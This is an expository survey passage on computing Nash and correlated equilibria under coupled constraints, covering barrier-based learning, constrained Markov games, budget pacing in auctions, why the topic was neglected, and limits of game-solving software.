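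If payoffs are smooth and strongly concave in each player's own strategy, training approaches a stationary point of average exploitability. After $T$ generator steps, the smallest squared gradient is of order $\log T/\sqrt T$, plus an error from the imperfect discriminator. But the proof requires both networks to be linear in their weights, apart from a constant, which excludes ordinary deep networks. A second result bounds how many training games are needed for the average gain in training to match the average on new games to within $\epsilon$. This number grows like $1/\epsilon^2$ times a measure of how flexible the networks are. Neither result guarantees an equilibrium in any particular game.

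Goktas and colleagues tested the method on exchange economies, where consumers trade goods they already own. As in Arrow and Debreu's model, budgets are player-specific constraints. The method's average exploitability was lower than that of two competing algorithms in every type of economy they tried. One of the competing algorithms was tâtonnement, which raises the prices of scarce goods and lowers those of goods in surplus. It converges in theory for some of these types of economy, including Cobb-Douglas economies, but the step size that works differs from one economy to the next. In another test, on an economy where tâtonnement is known to cycle, they started it close to the network's answer, and the prices still spiralled away from equilibrium.

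They also applied the method to a model of the Kyoto Protocol, in which countries choose emissions and can invest in each other's clean-up projects to raise their own emission caps. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve this model. The exploitability of the network's answers was about 0.5% of the average over all profiles. They report this as lower exploitability than about 99.5% of feasible profiles, but a ratio to the average doesn't show how many profiles did better.

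The network's predictions were also sometimes wrong even when their exploitability was low. A theoretical analysis of the two-country model divides the games into six regions by type of equilibrium, and the network got two of them wrong. In one, a country's equilibrium emissions are below its cap, but the network predicted that both countries would emit exactly their caps. The predicted profile is close to the equilibrium, but it would mislead a policymaker who wants to know whether a cap binds.

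### Strategies in whole numbers

Some strategies come only in whole units, such as the number of trucks to send. In ordinary optimisation, dropping this requirement gives a simpler problem whose optimal value bounds that of the original. In a game, dropping it also adds deviations, so an equilibrium in whole numbers may no longer be an equilibrium. Suppose the two users of the link must each take all of the capacity or none of it. Then $(0,1)$ is an equilibrium, because player 2 is equally happy with 0 and 1, and no capacity is left for player 1. With divisible capacity, player 2 would cut back to $\tfrac12$.

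*Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2025) searches for profiles where no player can gain by switching to another strategy that has whole numbers where required. The algorithm divides the space of profiles into regions and computes a lower bound on the players' total possible gain in each. If the bound is positive, the region contains no equilibrium and the algorithm discards it. If the best candidate has a fractional value where a whole number is required, the algorithm splits the region. If the candidate meets the whole-number requirements but isn't an equilibrium, the algorithm adds a cut, an inequality that excludes the candidate without excluding any equilibrium. If the algorithm discards every region, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

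Good cuts are easy to find when each player's constraints involve only their own strategy. If player $i$ would rather play $y_i$, the algorithm can add an inequality requiring $i$'s payoff to be at least what $y_i$ would give, since this holds in every equilibrium. *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?* (2026) cites an earlier method, the zero regrets algorithm of Dragotto and Scatamacchia, which uses such inequalities to find the best pure equilibrium.

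This can fail with coupled constraints because $y_i$ may be infeasible against other strategies. On the all-or-nothing link, player 1 would rather take the unit at $(0,0)$. Requiring player 1 to do at least as well as it would by taking the unit removes $(0,0)$, but it also removes $(0,1)$, where player 1 can't take the unit. The 2025 paper instead adapts intersection cuts from integer programming. Each cut removes part of a convex region that surrounds the candidate and contains no equilibrium. The cuts can become ever shallower, so the algorithm may run forever without finding an equilibrium or proving that none exists.

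*Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2025) computes approximate equilibria because exact ones often don't exist in such games. Each player's cost may exceed the best feasible cost by a chosen factor, a fixed amount, or both. For ordinary games, the guarantee that the method finishes requires each player to have only finitely many different sets of best responses. With a fallback strategy, the guarantee extends to generalized games under similar assumptions. A binary search then finds the smallest tolerance at which an equilibrium exists. The paper tests the methods on network-flow games and on games with concave quadratic costs.

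In the earlier game, player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 may not play 1 when player 1 does. If both must choose 0 or 1, the game has no equilibrium, because at each of the three permitted profiles some player can gain 1 by deviating. An approximate equilibrium exists only if the additive tolerance is at least 1, which is the largest gain possible in this game, so the concept isn't much use here. When strategies were divisible, some profiles came arbitrarily close to equilibrium.

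## Learning to play within constraints

Most of the algorithms so far run on a computer that has a full description of the game. Players in a network or a market usually know only their own payoffs and what they observe after acting. If they adjust their strategies from this feedback alone, they may never reach a constrained equilibrium. They may also violate the constraints while adjusting, which is harmless in a computation but matters when the strategies are real flows or bids.

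### A barrier that keeps every round feasible

On the shared link, raising a common price in proportion to the excess demand kept demand above capacity in every round. Jordan and Kamgarpour, in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, avoid this in potential games with shared constraints. Let $s_j(x)$ be the slack in constraint $j$, and let there be $b$ constraints. Each player $i$ replaces its payoff with

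$$B_i(x) = u_i(x) + \eta \sum_j \log s_j(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls to $-\infty$ as the slack runs out. In every round, all players simultaneously take a gradient step and project the result onto their own strategy sets:

$$x_i \leftarrow P_{X_i}\big[x_i + \gamma \nabla_{x_i} B_i(x)\big].$$

In effect, the barrier penalizes each player by $\eta/s_j$ for each unit of constraint $j$ that the player uses up. Every player adds the same barrier, so the game is still a potential game, and the players' separate steps add up to one gradient step on the potential plus the barrier.

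The step size $\gamma$ has to shrink near the boundary. Let $\beta$ be the smallest slack, $m$ the number of players, $L$ a bound on the slopes of the payoffs and constraints, and $M$ a bound on how fast those slopes change. The rule is

$$\gamma = \min\left\{ \frac{\beta}{2mL^2},\ \ \frac{1}{M\sqrt m + 2\eta M b/\beta + 4\eta L^2 b/\beta^2} \right\}.$$

The first term limits how much slack the players' own payoffs can use up in one round, and the second limits the effect of the barrier. With two or more players, a round can use up at most about 60% of any constraint's slack, so the next profile is also feasible. The players all observe the slack in the shared constraints, so they can compute the same step size without communicating, provided they know $L$, $M$ and the number of players and agree on $\eta$.

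With $\eta = 0.01$, the players on the link settle at about $(0.74, 0.24)$ and leave 2% of the capacity unused. Both face the same charge, about 0.52 per unit, so the result approaches the variational equilibrium $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ as $\eta$ shrinks. If player 1 used an $\eta$ twice as large as player 2's, the limit would be $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. A player therefore gains by using a smaller $\eta$ than the others, and the method does not prevent this.

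If payoffs and constraints are concave in each player's own strategy, no player can gain more than $\eta b$ by a feasible deviation from the point where the steps stop. At that point, each player's strategy maximises its payoff plus a weighted sum of the slacks in its $b$ constraints, where the weight on constraint $j$ is fixed at $\eta/s_j$ and $s_j$ is the current slack. Each weighted slack is currently $\eta$, and no feasible deviation can make it negative. A deviation can therefore lower the sum by at most $\eta b$, so it can raise the payoff by at most $\eta b$.

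With $\eta = \epsilon$, at least one of the first $O(\epsilon^{-3})$ profiles is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium. Without coupled constraints, the bound is $O(\epsilon^{-2})$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is a million rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The extra factor of $1/\epsilon$ arises because the slack near a binding constraint settles at a multiple of $\eta$, and the rule then allows only steps proportional to $\eta$. In the link example, the step size $\gamma$ ends at about 0.0012, whereas projected gradient worked with a step size of $\tfrac14$.

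The players also need a strictly feasible starting profile, which can be NP-hard to find when constraints are bilinear. In many applications one is obvious, such as sending almost nothing. The convergence proof further assumes that, near the boundary, some change of profile increases the slack at or above some minimum rate. In a potential game, the permitted profile with the highest potential is always an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't depend on the paper's general existence theorem, which has counterexamples.

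Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the method on a routing game with five players. Each sends a flow between 0 and 10 along a fixed path, earns 42 per unit and pays congestion costs on the links it uses. Total flow may not exceed 2.7 on one link and 7 on another. From starting flows of $\tfrac12$, the largest gain available to any player fell to zero, and both loads stayed below their limits throughout. Standard convex optimisation would also solve this game, because the constraints are linear and the potential is concave in all the flows together, so the test isn't demanding. In their other experiment, two players share one payoff and the product of their contributions may not exceed 0.15, which makes the permitted set nonconvex. The path again stayed feasible and ended at an approximate equilibrium near the boundary. Both experiments used exact gradients.

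Players who don't know the constraints in advance can't expect to satisfy them in every round. *Multi-agent Learning In Contextual Games Under Unknown Constraints* (2023) assumes that similar outcomes have similar payoffs and costs, and proves that the average violation tends to zero as play continues.

### Constraints in Markov games

In many repeated situations, players' current choices affect their later options. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models this with a state. In each round $t$, the players observe the state $s_t$ and choose actions $a_t$. Player $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s_t, a_t)$, and the state and actions determine the probability of each possible next state. A stationary policy $\pi_i$ specifies how player $i$ randomises in each state, regardless of the round or earlier history.

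A constrained Markov game adds costs $c_i(s_t, a_t)$ and limits their expected total over an episode:

$$V_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \alpha_i.$$

Other versions discount later costs or use the long-run average.

This constraint is usually coupled even if a player's cost in each round depends only on the state and its own action, because the other players affect the state. Suppose two radios share a channel for two rounds. Sending uses one unit of player 1's energy when the channel is clear and three when it is congested. The channel starts clear, and is congested in round 2 if player 2 sent in round 1. If player 2 sends in round 1 with probability $q$, player 1 uses an expected $2 + 2q$ units by sending in both rounds. With a budget of 3, player 1 can do this only if $q \le \tfrac12$. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008) study games without this link,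 in which each player has an independent state process and the players are coupled only through their costs.

Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that a constrained Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies if each player, whatever the others do, has a policy that strictly satisfies its own constraints (a strong Slater condition). In the radio example, player 1 has such a policy because it can stay silent. For long-run average costs, they also assume that play can move between any two states. Bernasconi and colleagues use this theorem to prove that constrained Phi-equilibria exist.

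The theorem resembles Debreu's, but expected payoffs and costs aren't concave or convex in a player's policy. Describing a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action solves this problem. When the opponents' policies are fixed, these frequencies form a convex set, and payoffs and costs are linear in them. Each player's best response solves a linear programme, and an equilibrium is a fixed point of the players' linked programmes.

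Less is known about games with more general state spaces. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, in *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022), prove that approximate stationary equilibria exist. Taking limits of these gives a weak form of correlated equilibrium.

### Learning separately in Markov potential games

A Markov potential game has a potential $\Phi$ over joint policies. When the players share a limit on expected cost, a joint policy that optimises $\Phi$ within that limit is an equilibrium. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the obvious way to learn such a policy, which is to penalise the cost and let all players learn in the resulting unconstrained game, can fail.

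Suppose a single player in a one-round game chooses between A, which has reward 1 and cost 1, and B, which has reward 0 and cost 0. The player's expected cost may not exceed $\tfrac12$, so its best policy is to choose each action with probability $\tfrac12$, for an expected reward of $\tfrac12$. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, A and B are equally good, so this policy is also optimal when the penalty replaces the constraint.

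Suppose instead that two players choose independently. Each earns 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise, and the shared cost is 1 if anyone chooses A. At a price of 1, "both A" and "both B" are again equally good, and an even mixture of the two would earn $\tfrac12$. But independent players can't mix between these outcomes without sometimes miscoordinating. The best they can do within the limit is to each choose A with probability 0.29, which earns about 0.09. The price therefore leads them either to "both A", which costs twice the limit, or to "both B", which earns nothing.

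Alatur and colleagues instead let players take turns updating their policies, which requires someone to organise the turns. Because the others' policies stay fixed, the player whose turn it is has a single-player problem, which can be solved using Lagrange multipliers.

Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, remove the turns. Treating $\Phi$ as a cost to minimise, their method moves from the joint policy $\pi^t$ to an approximate solution of

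$$\min_\pi\ \Phi(\pi) + \tau\|\pi - \pi^t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) + \tau\|\pi - \pi^t\|^2 \le \alpha - \beta.$$

With a large enough $\tau$, the squared terms make both functions convex, and an exact solution satisfies the original constraint with at least $\beta$ to spare. To approximate the solution, each player takes many small gradient steps in its own policy. Each step lowers the player's own objective if the shared cost is within a tolerance of the limit, and lowers the shared cost otherwise. It also pulls the player back towards its policy in $\pi^t$.

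With exact gradients, the method visits an $\epsilon$-equilibrium within $O(\epsilon^{-4})$ steps, because it makes $O(\epsilon^{-2})$ moves of $O(\epsilon^{-2})$ steps each. If players estimate gradients from sampled episodes, the bound is about $\epsilon^{-7}$ samples, compared with $\epsilon^{-4.5}$ for the best earlier independent method without constraints. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is ten million samples instead of about 32,000, again ignoring constants. If the players take turns, they need only about $\epsilon^{-5}$ samples, even with constraints.

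The small steps can break the constraint, so this method is less safe during learning than the log barrier. It also needs a strictly feasible start and a Slater condition that holds with the same margin for every subproblem. The players are not fully independent, because they must all run the same algorithm and pick the same small step as the result of each move.

All players must also have the same cost. For players with the same cost but different limits, Jordan, Barakat and He suggest imposing the strictest limit on everyone. The result is safe, but it need not be an equilibrium of the original game, because a player with a looser limit may gain by exceeding the strictest one.

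In one of the two simulations, 2, 4 or 8 factories choose between clean production, which earns 2, and dirty production, which earns 4. If any factory chooses dirty production, all of them pay a tax of 4 in the next round. A shared constraint limits how often factories choose clean production, to keep total output up. The other simulation is an energy market with a limit on total supply. Learning converged in both, and the final policies satisfied the constraints approximately or on average.

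### A guarantee that holds only in expectation

A mediator would solve the two players' coordination problem by telling them to play "both A" half the time and "both B" otherwise. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, use prices to look for such correlated policies. Each round of their algorithm has two steps:

1. Given each player's prices, compute an approximate correlated equilibrium of the unconstrained game in which players pay those prices for their costs.
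2. Raise a player's price if its cost exceeds the limit, and lower it if there is slack.

After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. They prove that the constraint violation and the most a player could gain by a feasible deviation both shrink like $1/\sqrt T$ in expectation, apart from the error in step 1.

The example of a single player choosing between A and B shows that a guarantee on the expected gain is weak. The first step returns A when the Lagrange multiplier is below 1 and B when it is above 1, so the multiplier climbs to about 1 and the rounds then alternate between A and B. The algorithm may return either policy, and neither is close to an equilibrium, because A exceeds the cost limit by $\tfrac12$ and a player using B could gain $\tfrac12$ by mixing A and B evenly.

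The expected gain is still about zero, because the best feasible deviation from A lowers the payoff by $\tfrac12$, which cancels the gain of $\tfrac12$ from B. The gain is guaranteed to be nonnegative only for feasible policies. The bound on the violation is false in this example, because overruns are not offset against slack and the expected overrun stays near $\tfrac14$ however long the algorithm runs.

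Another option is to average the rounds instead of picking one. This works with a single player, since the average of A and B is the even mixture. With several players it can fail, as it did in the game with Up and Down. The algorithm for Markov games averages the rounds, and Bernasconi and colleagues object to it because this can fail.

Chen and colleagues haven't shown that a constrained correlated equilibrium of a Markov game can be computed in polynomial time, though their paper claims it. The later proof of PPAD-completeness for ordinary games makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely, since an ordinary game is a Markov game with one round.

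*The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) also solves a sequence of games with penalties in place of the constraints, but it treats the whole sequence of solutions as the answer, called a nonstationary Nash solution. In the one-player example, alternating between A and B does keep the average cost at the allowed limit.

*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a budget that players may never exceed at any point in an episode. The costs so far determine which actions are still allowed, and a sequence of linear programmes can solve the resulting game. Tracking exact costs can require a huge number of states, so the algorithm rounds the costs. It then finds equilibria in polynomial time that approximately satisfy the budgets.

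*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents who jointly maximise their average payoff, each under its own safety constraint. Agents exchange policy parameters and Lagrange multipliers only with their neighbours. The algorithm approaches a point that nearly satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, and the paper distinguishes such a point from a Nash equilibrium. Some error remains because each agent uses information only from its part of the network, but this error shrinks as that part grows.

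### Bidding on a budget

Advertisers who bid in thousands of online auctions a day usually have a daily budget. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's spending depends on its rivals' bids. The budget is therefore a player-specific coupled constraint.

Pacing means scaling down all of one's bids by the same factor to stay within budget. To see why this makes sense, suppose a bidder values an item at $v$ and would have to pay $p$. If $\mu$ is the multiplier on its budget, each unit of money effectively costs it $1+\mu$, so it wants the item when $v \ge (1+\mu)p$. It achieves this in every auction by bidding

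$$\frac{v}{1+\mu}.$$

In a pacing equilibrium, every bidder multiplies its values by a factor to set its bids, and stays within budget. Any bidder with money left over bids its full value. Tied bidders may split the item or take turns winning it in repeated auctions.

There can be several pacing equilibria. Suppose bidder 1 values item X at 10 and item Y at 5, bidder 2 has the opposite values, and each has a budget of 4:

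| Pacing factors | Payments | Value received minus payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 3.5 and 4 | 7.5 and 4 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 4 and 3.5 | 4 and 7.5 |

In the second row, bidder 1's full bid of 5 makes item Y too expensive for bidder 2, which can afford only 80% of it. Bidder 2 therefore scales down its bids, which makes item X cheap for bidder 1.

Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues proved that second-price auctions always have a pacing equilibrium, but that finding the one with the highest revenue is NP-hard. Xi Chen, Kroer and Kumar later proved that finding any pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

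Pacing factors are easier to compute in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids. They are unique and can be computed with a convex programme. In the example, both factors are 0.4, so each bidder pays 4 for its preferred item. But this isn't a generalized Nash equilibrium, because the rival bids only 2 for that item and either bidder could win its preferred item for slightly more than 2.

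A bidder can learn its factor by raising $\mu$ after spending more than its average budget per auction and lowering $\mu$ after spending less. Without budgets, the average play of many learning bidders would approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* motivates its hardness proof with the question of whether bidders with budgets similarly approach a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium. If efficient learning rules always led to such an equilibrium, a computer could simulate the learners and solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

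That rules out a general guarantee, unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy to solve. But the proof doesn't use auctions, so budgeted bidding could still be an easier special case. The proof also doesn't apply when each bidder's limit depends only on its own bids. In that case, independent learning reaches a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium.

Coupled budgets also make learning harder for a single player, even with unlimited computing power. In the game with Up and Down, suppose player 2 must keep its average cost over $T$ rounds at or below zero, and player 1 plays Up for the first half. To stay within the limit in case player 1 continues with Up, player 2 must play Right in at most $T/3$ rounds in total. If player 1 instead switches to Down, player 2's average payoff is then at most $\tfrac13$, whereas always playing Right would have met the limit and earned $\tfrac12$. A bidder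 faces the same problem when it doesn't know whether cheaper auctions are still to come.

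## Why computational game theory paid constraints little attention

Budgets, capacities and safety limits are common in practice, but most algorithms for computing equilibria ignore them. In 2023, Bernasconi and colleagues wrote that researchers had "largely neglected" the computation of equilibria under constraints. They said that algorithms for generalized Nash equilibrium were efficient only under "very stringent assumptions". They knew of only one earlier attempt for correlated equilibrium, the 2022 algorithm for Markov games by Chen and colleagues.

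### How far the claim holds

Operations research, the field that applies optimisation to planning and engineering, paid constraints more attention. According to Facchinei and Kanzow, economists did almost all the work on generalized games until about 1990, and mostly tried to weaken the assumptions of existence theorems. In 1993 Robinson used such games to measure effectiveness in combat models, and computed equilibria for some of them. Scotti applied them to structural design at about the same time. Research grew faster from the mid-1990s, partly because of the liberalisation of electricity, gas and telecommunications markets, where competing firms share a network. In 2022, Braouezec and Kiani described a large mathematical literature on existence and algorithms, but found few applications in economics.

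*A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* noted in 2012 that much was known about convex shared constraints, but much less about coupled constraints that players don't share, even when those constraints are convex.

Bernasconi and colleagues also say that the existing algorithms need stronger assumptions than algorithms for ordinary Nash equilibrium. This is true of methods that project onto a moving set, which require the set to move slowly. But in jointly convex games, finding a variational equilibrium requires the same monotonicity condition as finding a Nash equilibrium without coupled constraints.

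Computer scientists had also studied coupled constraints in particular models. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods, so what each buyer can afford depends on the prices. Goktas and Greenwald trace the computational study of these markets to a 2002 paper by Devanur and colleagues, which gave a polynomial-time algorithm for linear utilities. Work on pacing equilibria in auctions is another example. But computer scientists neglected the general problem, in which any game can have coupled constraints.

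The claim is most accurate for correlated equilibrium. Boufous and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that no solution concept yet combined correlation with coupled constraints. They overlooked Hakami and Dehghan, who had defined one for Markov games in 2015, but there was still very little work on adding constraints to a concept that Aumann introduced in 1974. A good explanation of the neglect should therefore cover why it affected correlated equilibrium in particular.

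### The objection that it is not a game

In an influential 1983 book, the economist Tatsuro Ichiishi argued that an abstract economy, Arrow and Debreu's name for a generalized game, "is not a game". A player can't know which of its strategies are feasible until it knows the others' strategies, and the others face the same problem. Ichiishi thought the model was useful only for proving existence theorems.

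If two users of a link each claim three quarters of its capacity without seeing the other's claim, the model doesn't specify what happens. In an ordinary game, a player who guesses wrongly about the others may get a poor payoff, but every combination of choices has an outcome.

There are several replies, and each interprets the model differently:

- **It describes stable outcomes.** Facchinei and Kanzow defend the model's power to describe and explain. If a link is already full, each user can see how much room is left, so each knows its feasible set. An equilibrium is then a state that can persist, however the users reached it. This reply is less convincing for a game that people play only once.
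- **It is a design tool.** A planner who computes an equilibrium and imposes it, such as the operator of broadband lines, chooses for everyone, so nobody has to guess. Facchinei and Kanzow also mention using the model to set taxes and design protocols. But if nobody is really playing, the planner needs some other reason to want an equilibrium.
- **It describes a binding agreement.** Braouezec and Kiani consider countries that agree to cap their total emissions, so that each may emit only what the others leave. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* likewise suggests that treaties could enforce a shared constraint. An agreement on the cap isn't enough, though, because two countries that each plan to emit three quarters of it will exceed it. They also have to agree on a division. Braouezec and Kiani assume that the players communicate before the game,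 and acknowledge that long negotiations can be costly.
- **The players move in sequence.** Goktas and Greenwald repeat Ichiishi's objection and instead let one player commit first. This removes the circularity if the first player's options don't depend on the second player's choice. It also changes the solution. In a zero-sum game, a player who commits first does at least as well as in any generalized Nash equilibrium, because it can always commit to its equilibrium strategy, to which the opponent's equilibrium strategy is a best response.

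Some computer scientists clearly shared Ichiishi's objection, but there is little evidence that it kept them away from the subject. Goktas and Greenwald themselves published algorithms for generalized Nash equilibrium a year later. The objection is also weakest against correlated equilibrium. A mediator who draws outcomes from a permitted distribution sees all the recommendations, so players who obey satisfy the constraints without knowing what the others were told. If the objection were the main reason for the neglect, correlated equilibrium should have received more attention than Nash equilibrium, but it received less.

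### Constraints that disappear into the strategy set

Another possible reason is that the easiest constraints fit into standard game theory without being treated as constraints. A theorem that holds for any compact convex strategy sets already covers limits on a player's own strategy. Constraints that depend on moves the player has already seen, as in chess, don't require a new kind of equilibrium either.

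Braouezec and Kiani observe that in most applied models, players affect one another only through their payoffs. Facchinei and Kanzow's survey, by contrast, treats own-strategy constraints as a special case of coupled ones and doesn't distinguish between them. Coupled constraints appear on the survey's first page, but someone who learns game theory from payoff tables and poker may never encounter them.

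None of these researchers gives this habit as a reason for the neglect, so the link is an inference. The habit could have misled people about correlated equilibrium in particular, because which deviations are safe there can depend on the mediator's recommendations, even if each player's constraint concerns only its own actions.

### A problem that was already hard

Bernasconi and colleagues point to the difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium. A generalized Nash equilibrium is at least as hard to compute, so any efficient algorithm had to rely on special assumptions such as monotonicity.

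The difficulty of computing Nash equilibria plausibly explains why computer scientists avoided generalized Nash equilibrium after about 2006, when the main hardness results appeared. It doesn't explain why they also avoided constrained correlated equilibrium. They usually dealt with the hardness of Nash equilibrium by studying correlated equilibrium instead, so adding constraints to it was a natural next step. Bernasconi and colleagues call it surprising that almost nobody had tried this.

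### Tools that assume fixed deviations

Linear programming and independent learning, the standard methods for computing correlated equilibria, assume that each player's possible deviations stay the same whatever the mediator recommends. Coupled constraints break this assumption, so Bernasconi and colleagues could offer a learning algorithm only for the special case of fixed safe deviations.

The two earlier attempts on Markov games show what can go wrong without this assumption. Hakami and Dehghan considered only deterministic deviations, which are enough in games without constraints. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that, with constraints, a player may have no safe deterministic deviation even if it has safe randomised ones. The equilibrium condition then places no restriction on that player. Chen and colleagues allowed randomised deviations, but their algorithm guarantees the equilibrium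 conditions only in expectation.

Tools for zero-sum games can fail too. Goktas and Greenwald illustrate this with their earlier example, in which player 1 chooses $x$ to minimise $x^2 + y + 1$, and player 2 then chooses $y$ to maximise it, subject to $x + y \le 0$. Player 2's best response is $y = -x$. A standard algorithm computes this response, holds $y$ fixed, and moves $x$ against the gradient of the payoff:

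$$x \leftarrow x - \gamma \cdot 2x.$$

With small steps, $x$ approaches 0 instead of the solution, $\tfrac12$, because the algorithm does not account for how raising $x$ forces player 2 to lower $y$. Substituting $y = -x$ before taking the gradient gives $2x - 1$, and the missing $-1$ comes from the multiplier on the constraint. When the players' sets are independent, this term does not arise, and the standard algorithm uses the right gradient.

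These failures are well documented, but it is an inference that they discouraged researchers. Of all the explanations, this one best fits the neglect of correlated equilibrium, because coupled constraints remove the convex set of solutions and the simple learning rules that made correlated equilibrium attractive.

### One problem under many names

Facchinei and Kanzow report that researchers in different fields sometimes worked "independently and unaware of existing results". The variety of names can't have helped:

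| Name | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Social equilibrium | Debreu's existence theorem of 1952 |
| Abstract economy | Arrow and Debreu's market model of 1954 |
| Pseudo-game | Ichiishi's book, and later Goktas and Greenwald |
| Coupled constraint equilibrium | Krawczyk's work on pollution |
| Constrained Nash equilibrium | Altman and Shwartz's work on Markov games |
| Generalized Nash equilibrium problem | Operations research |

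The sequential zero-sum version has its own history, which Goktas and Greenwald trace to Abraham Wald's 1945 work on statistical decisions. They note that a variant of it is the main model in robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up in the worst case.

Some researchers duplicated one another's work. Braouezec and Kiani's main theorem is that converting individual constraints into a shared one preserves every equilibrium, and they acknowledge that *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* independently proved a similar result. In 2023, Boufous et al. and Bernasconi et al. each introduced constrained correlated equilibrium as a new concept.

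Still, different names can explain only part of the neglect. Both of those 2023 papers cite Rosen and the survey by Facchinei and Kanzow, so their authors knew the work on generalized Nash equilibrium. And there was hardly any work in other fields to overlook for correlated equilibrium.

### What game-solving software allows

Standard software for solving games offers little support for constraints. A widely used example is Gambit, which Richard McKelvey started at the California Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s. The Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026) lists ten methods for computing equilibria, and none of the descriptions mentions constraints on mixed strategies. The project's *An overview of Gambit* says the software handles only finite games. This excludes examples like the shared link, where players can choose any amount of capacity.

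A Gambit user can still represent some constraints. To ban an action, the user leaves it out of the payoff table. For a linear constraint on a player's own mixed strategy, the user can enter each corner of the feasible set as an action, as in the earlier table for capped matching pennies. A game tree can make a player's available actions depend on earlier moves, but only on those the player has seen, so it can't express a coupled constraint on simultaneous choices.

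The obvious workaround is to give forbidden outcomes a very low payoff, but this can add false equilibria, as the infinite penalty did in the cake example. Suppose a user bans mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma by changing both players' payoffs there from 1 to $-1000$. The two equilibria of the constrained game, in which one player defects and the other cooperates, survive. But there is also a third, in which each player defects with probability

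$$\frac{2}{1002} \approx 0.002.$$

In this equilibrium, both players almost always cooperate, and each has an expected payoff of about 2.99. A larger penalty moves the equilibrium closer to mutual cooperation, which isn't an equilibrium of the constrained game.

OpenSpiel, a library for research on learning and search in games, has similar limits. According to OpenSpiel's *Core API Reference*, the software can check that an action is legal before applying it to the current state. This suits rules like those of chess, but not limits on expected cost. None of the roughly 60 entries in OpenSpiel's *Available algorithms* is for generalized or constrained equilibria. The list includes several versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, but not the 2018 version with constraints. The closest entry is restricted Nash response, which imposes an own-strategy constraint by assuming that an opponent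 follows a known strategy with some fixed probability.

Operations researchers have better tools. GAMS, a language for describing optimisation problems, lets users declare a constraint that appears in several agents' problems, mainly to model shared resources (see *Equilibrium Problems with Shared Constraints* in its manual). Bemporad's Python library, from December 2025, also accepts them.

### Work since 2023

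Computer scientists have since filled much of the gap in the theory. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* reports growing interest in the subject in economics and computer science. It also settles the main question left open in 2023 by proving that finding any constrained correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The lack of an efficient general algorithm is therefore probably due to the problem's difficulty, not neglect. More attention would have revealed that difficulty and the easy special cases sooner.

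Player-specific constraints still get less attention than shared ones. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* concentrates on shared constraints, partly because its concavity condition doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when players' constraints differ. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, from November 2026, also covers only shared constraints. Gambit does not yet implement the new theory, and its March 2026 documentation still describes no solver for constrained equilibria.
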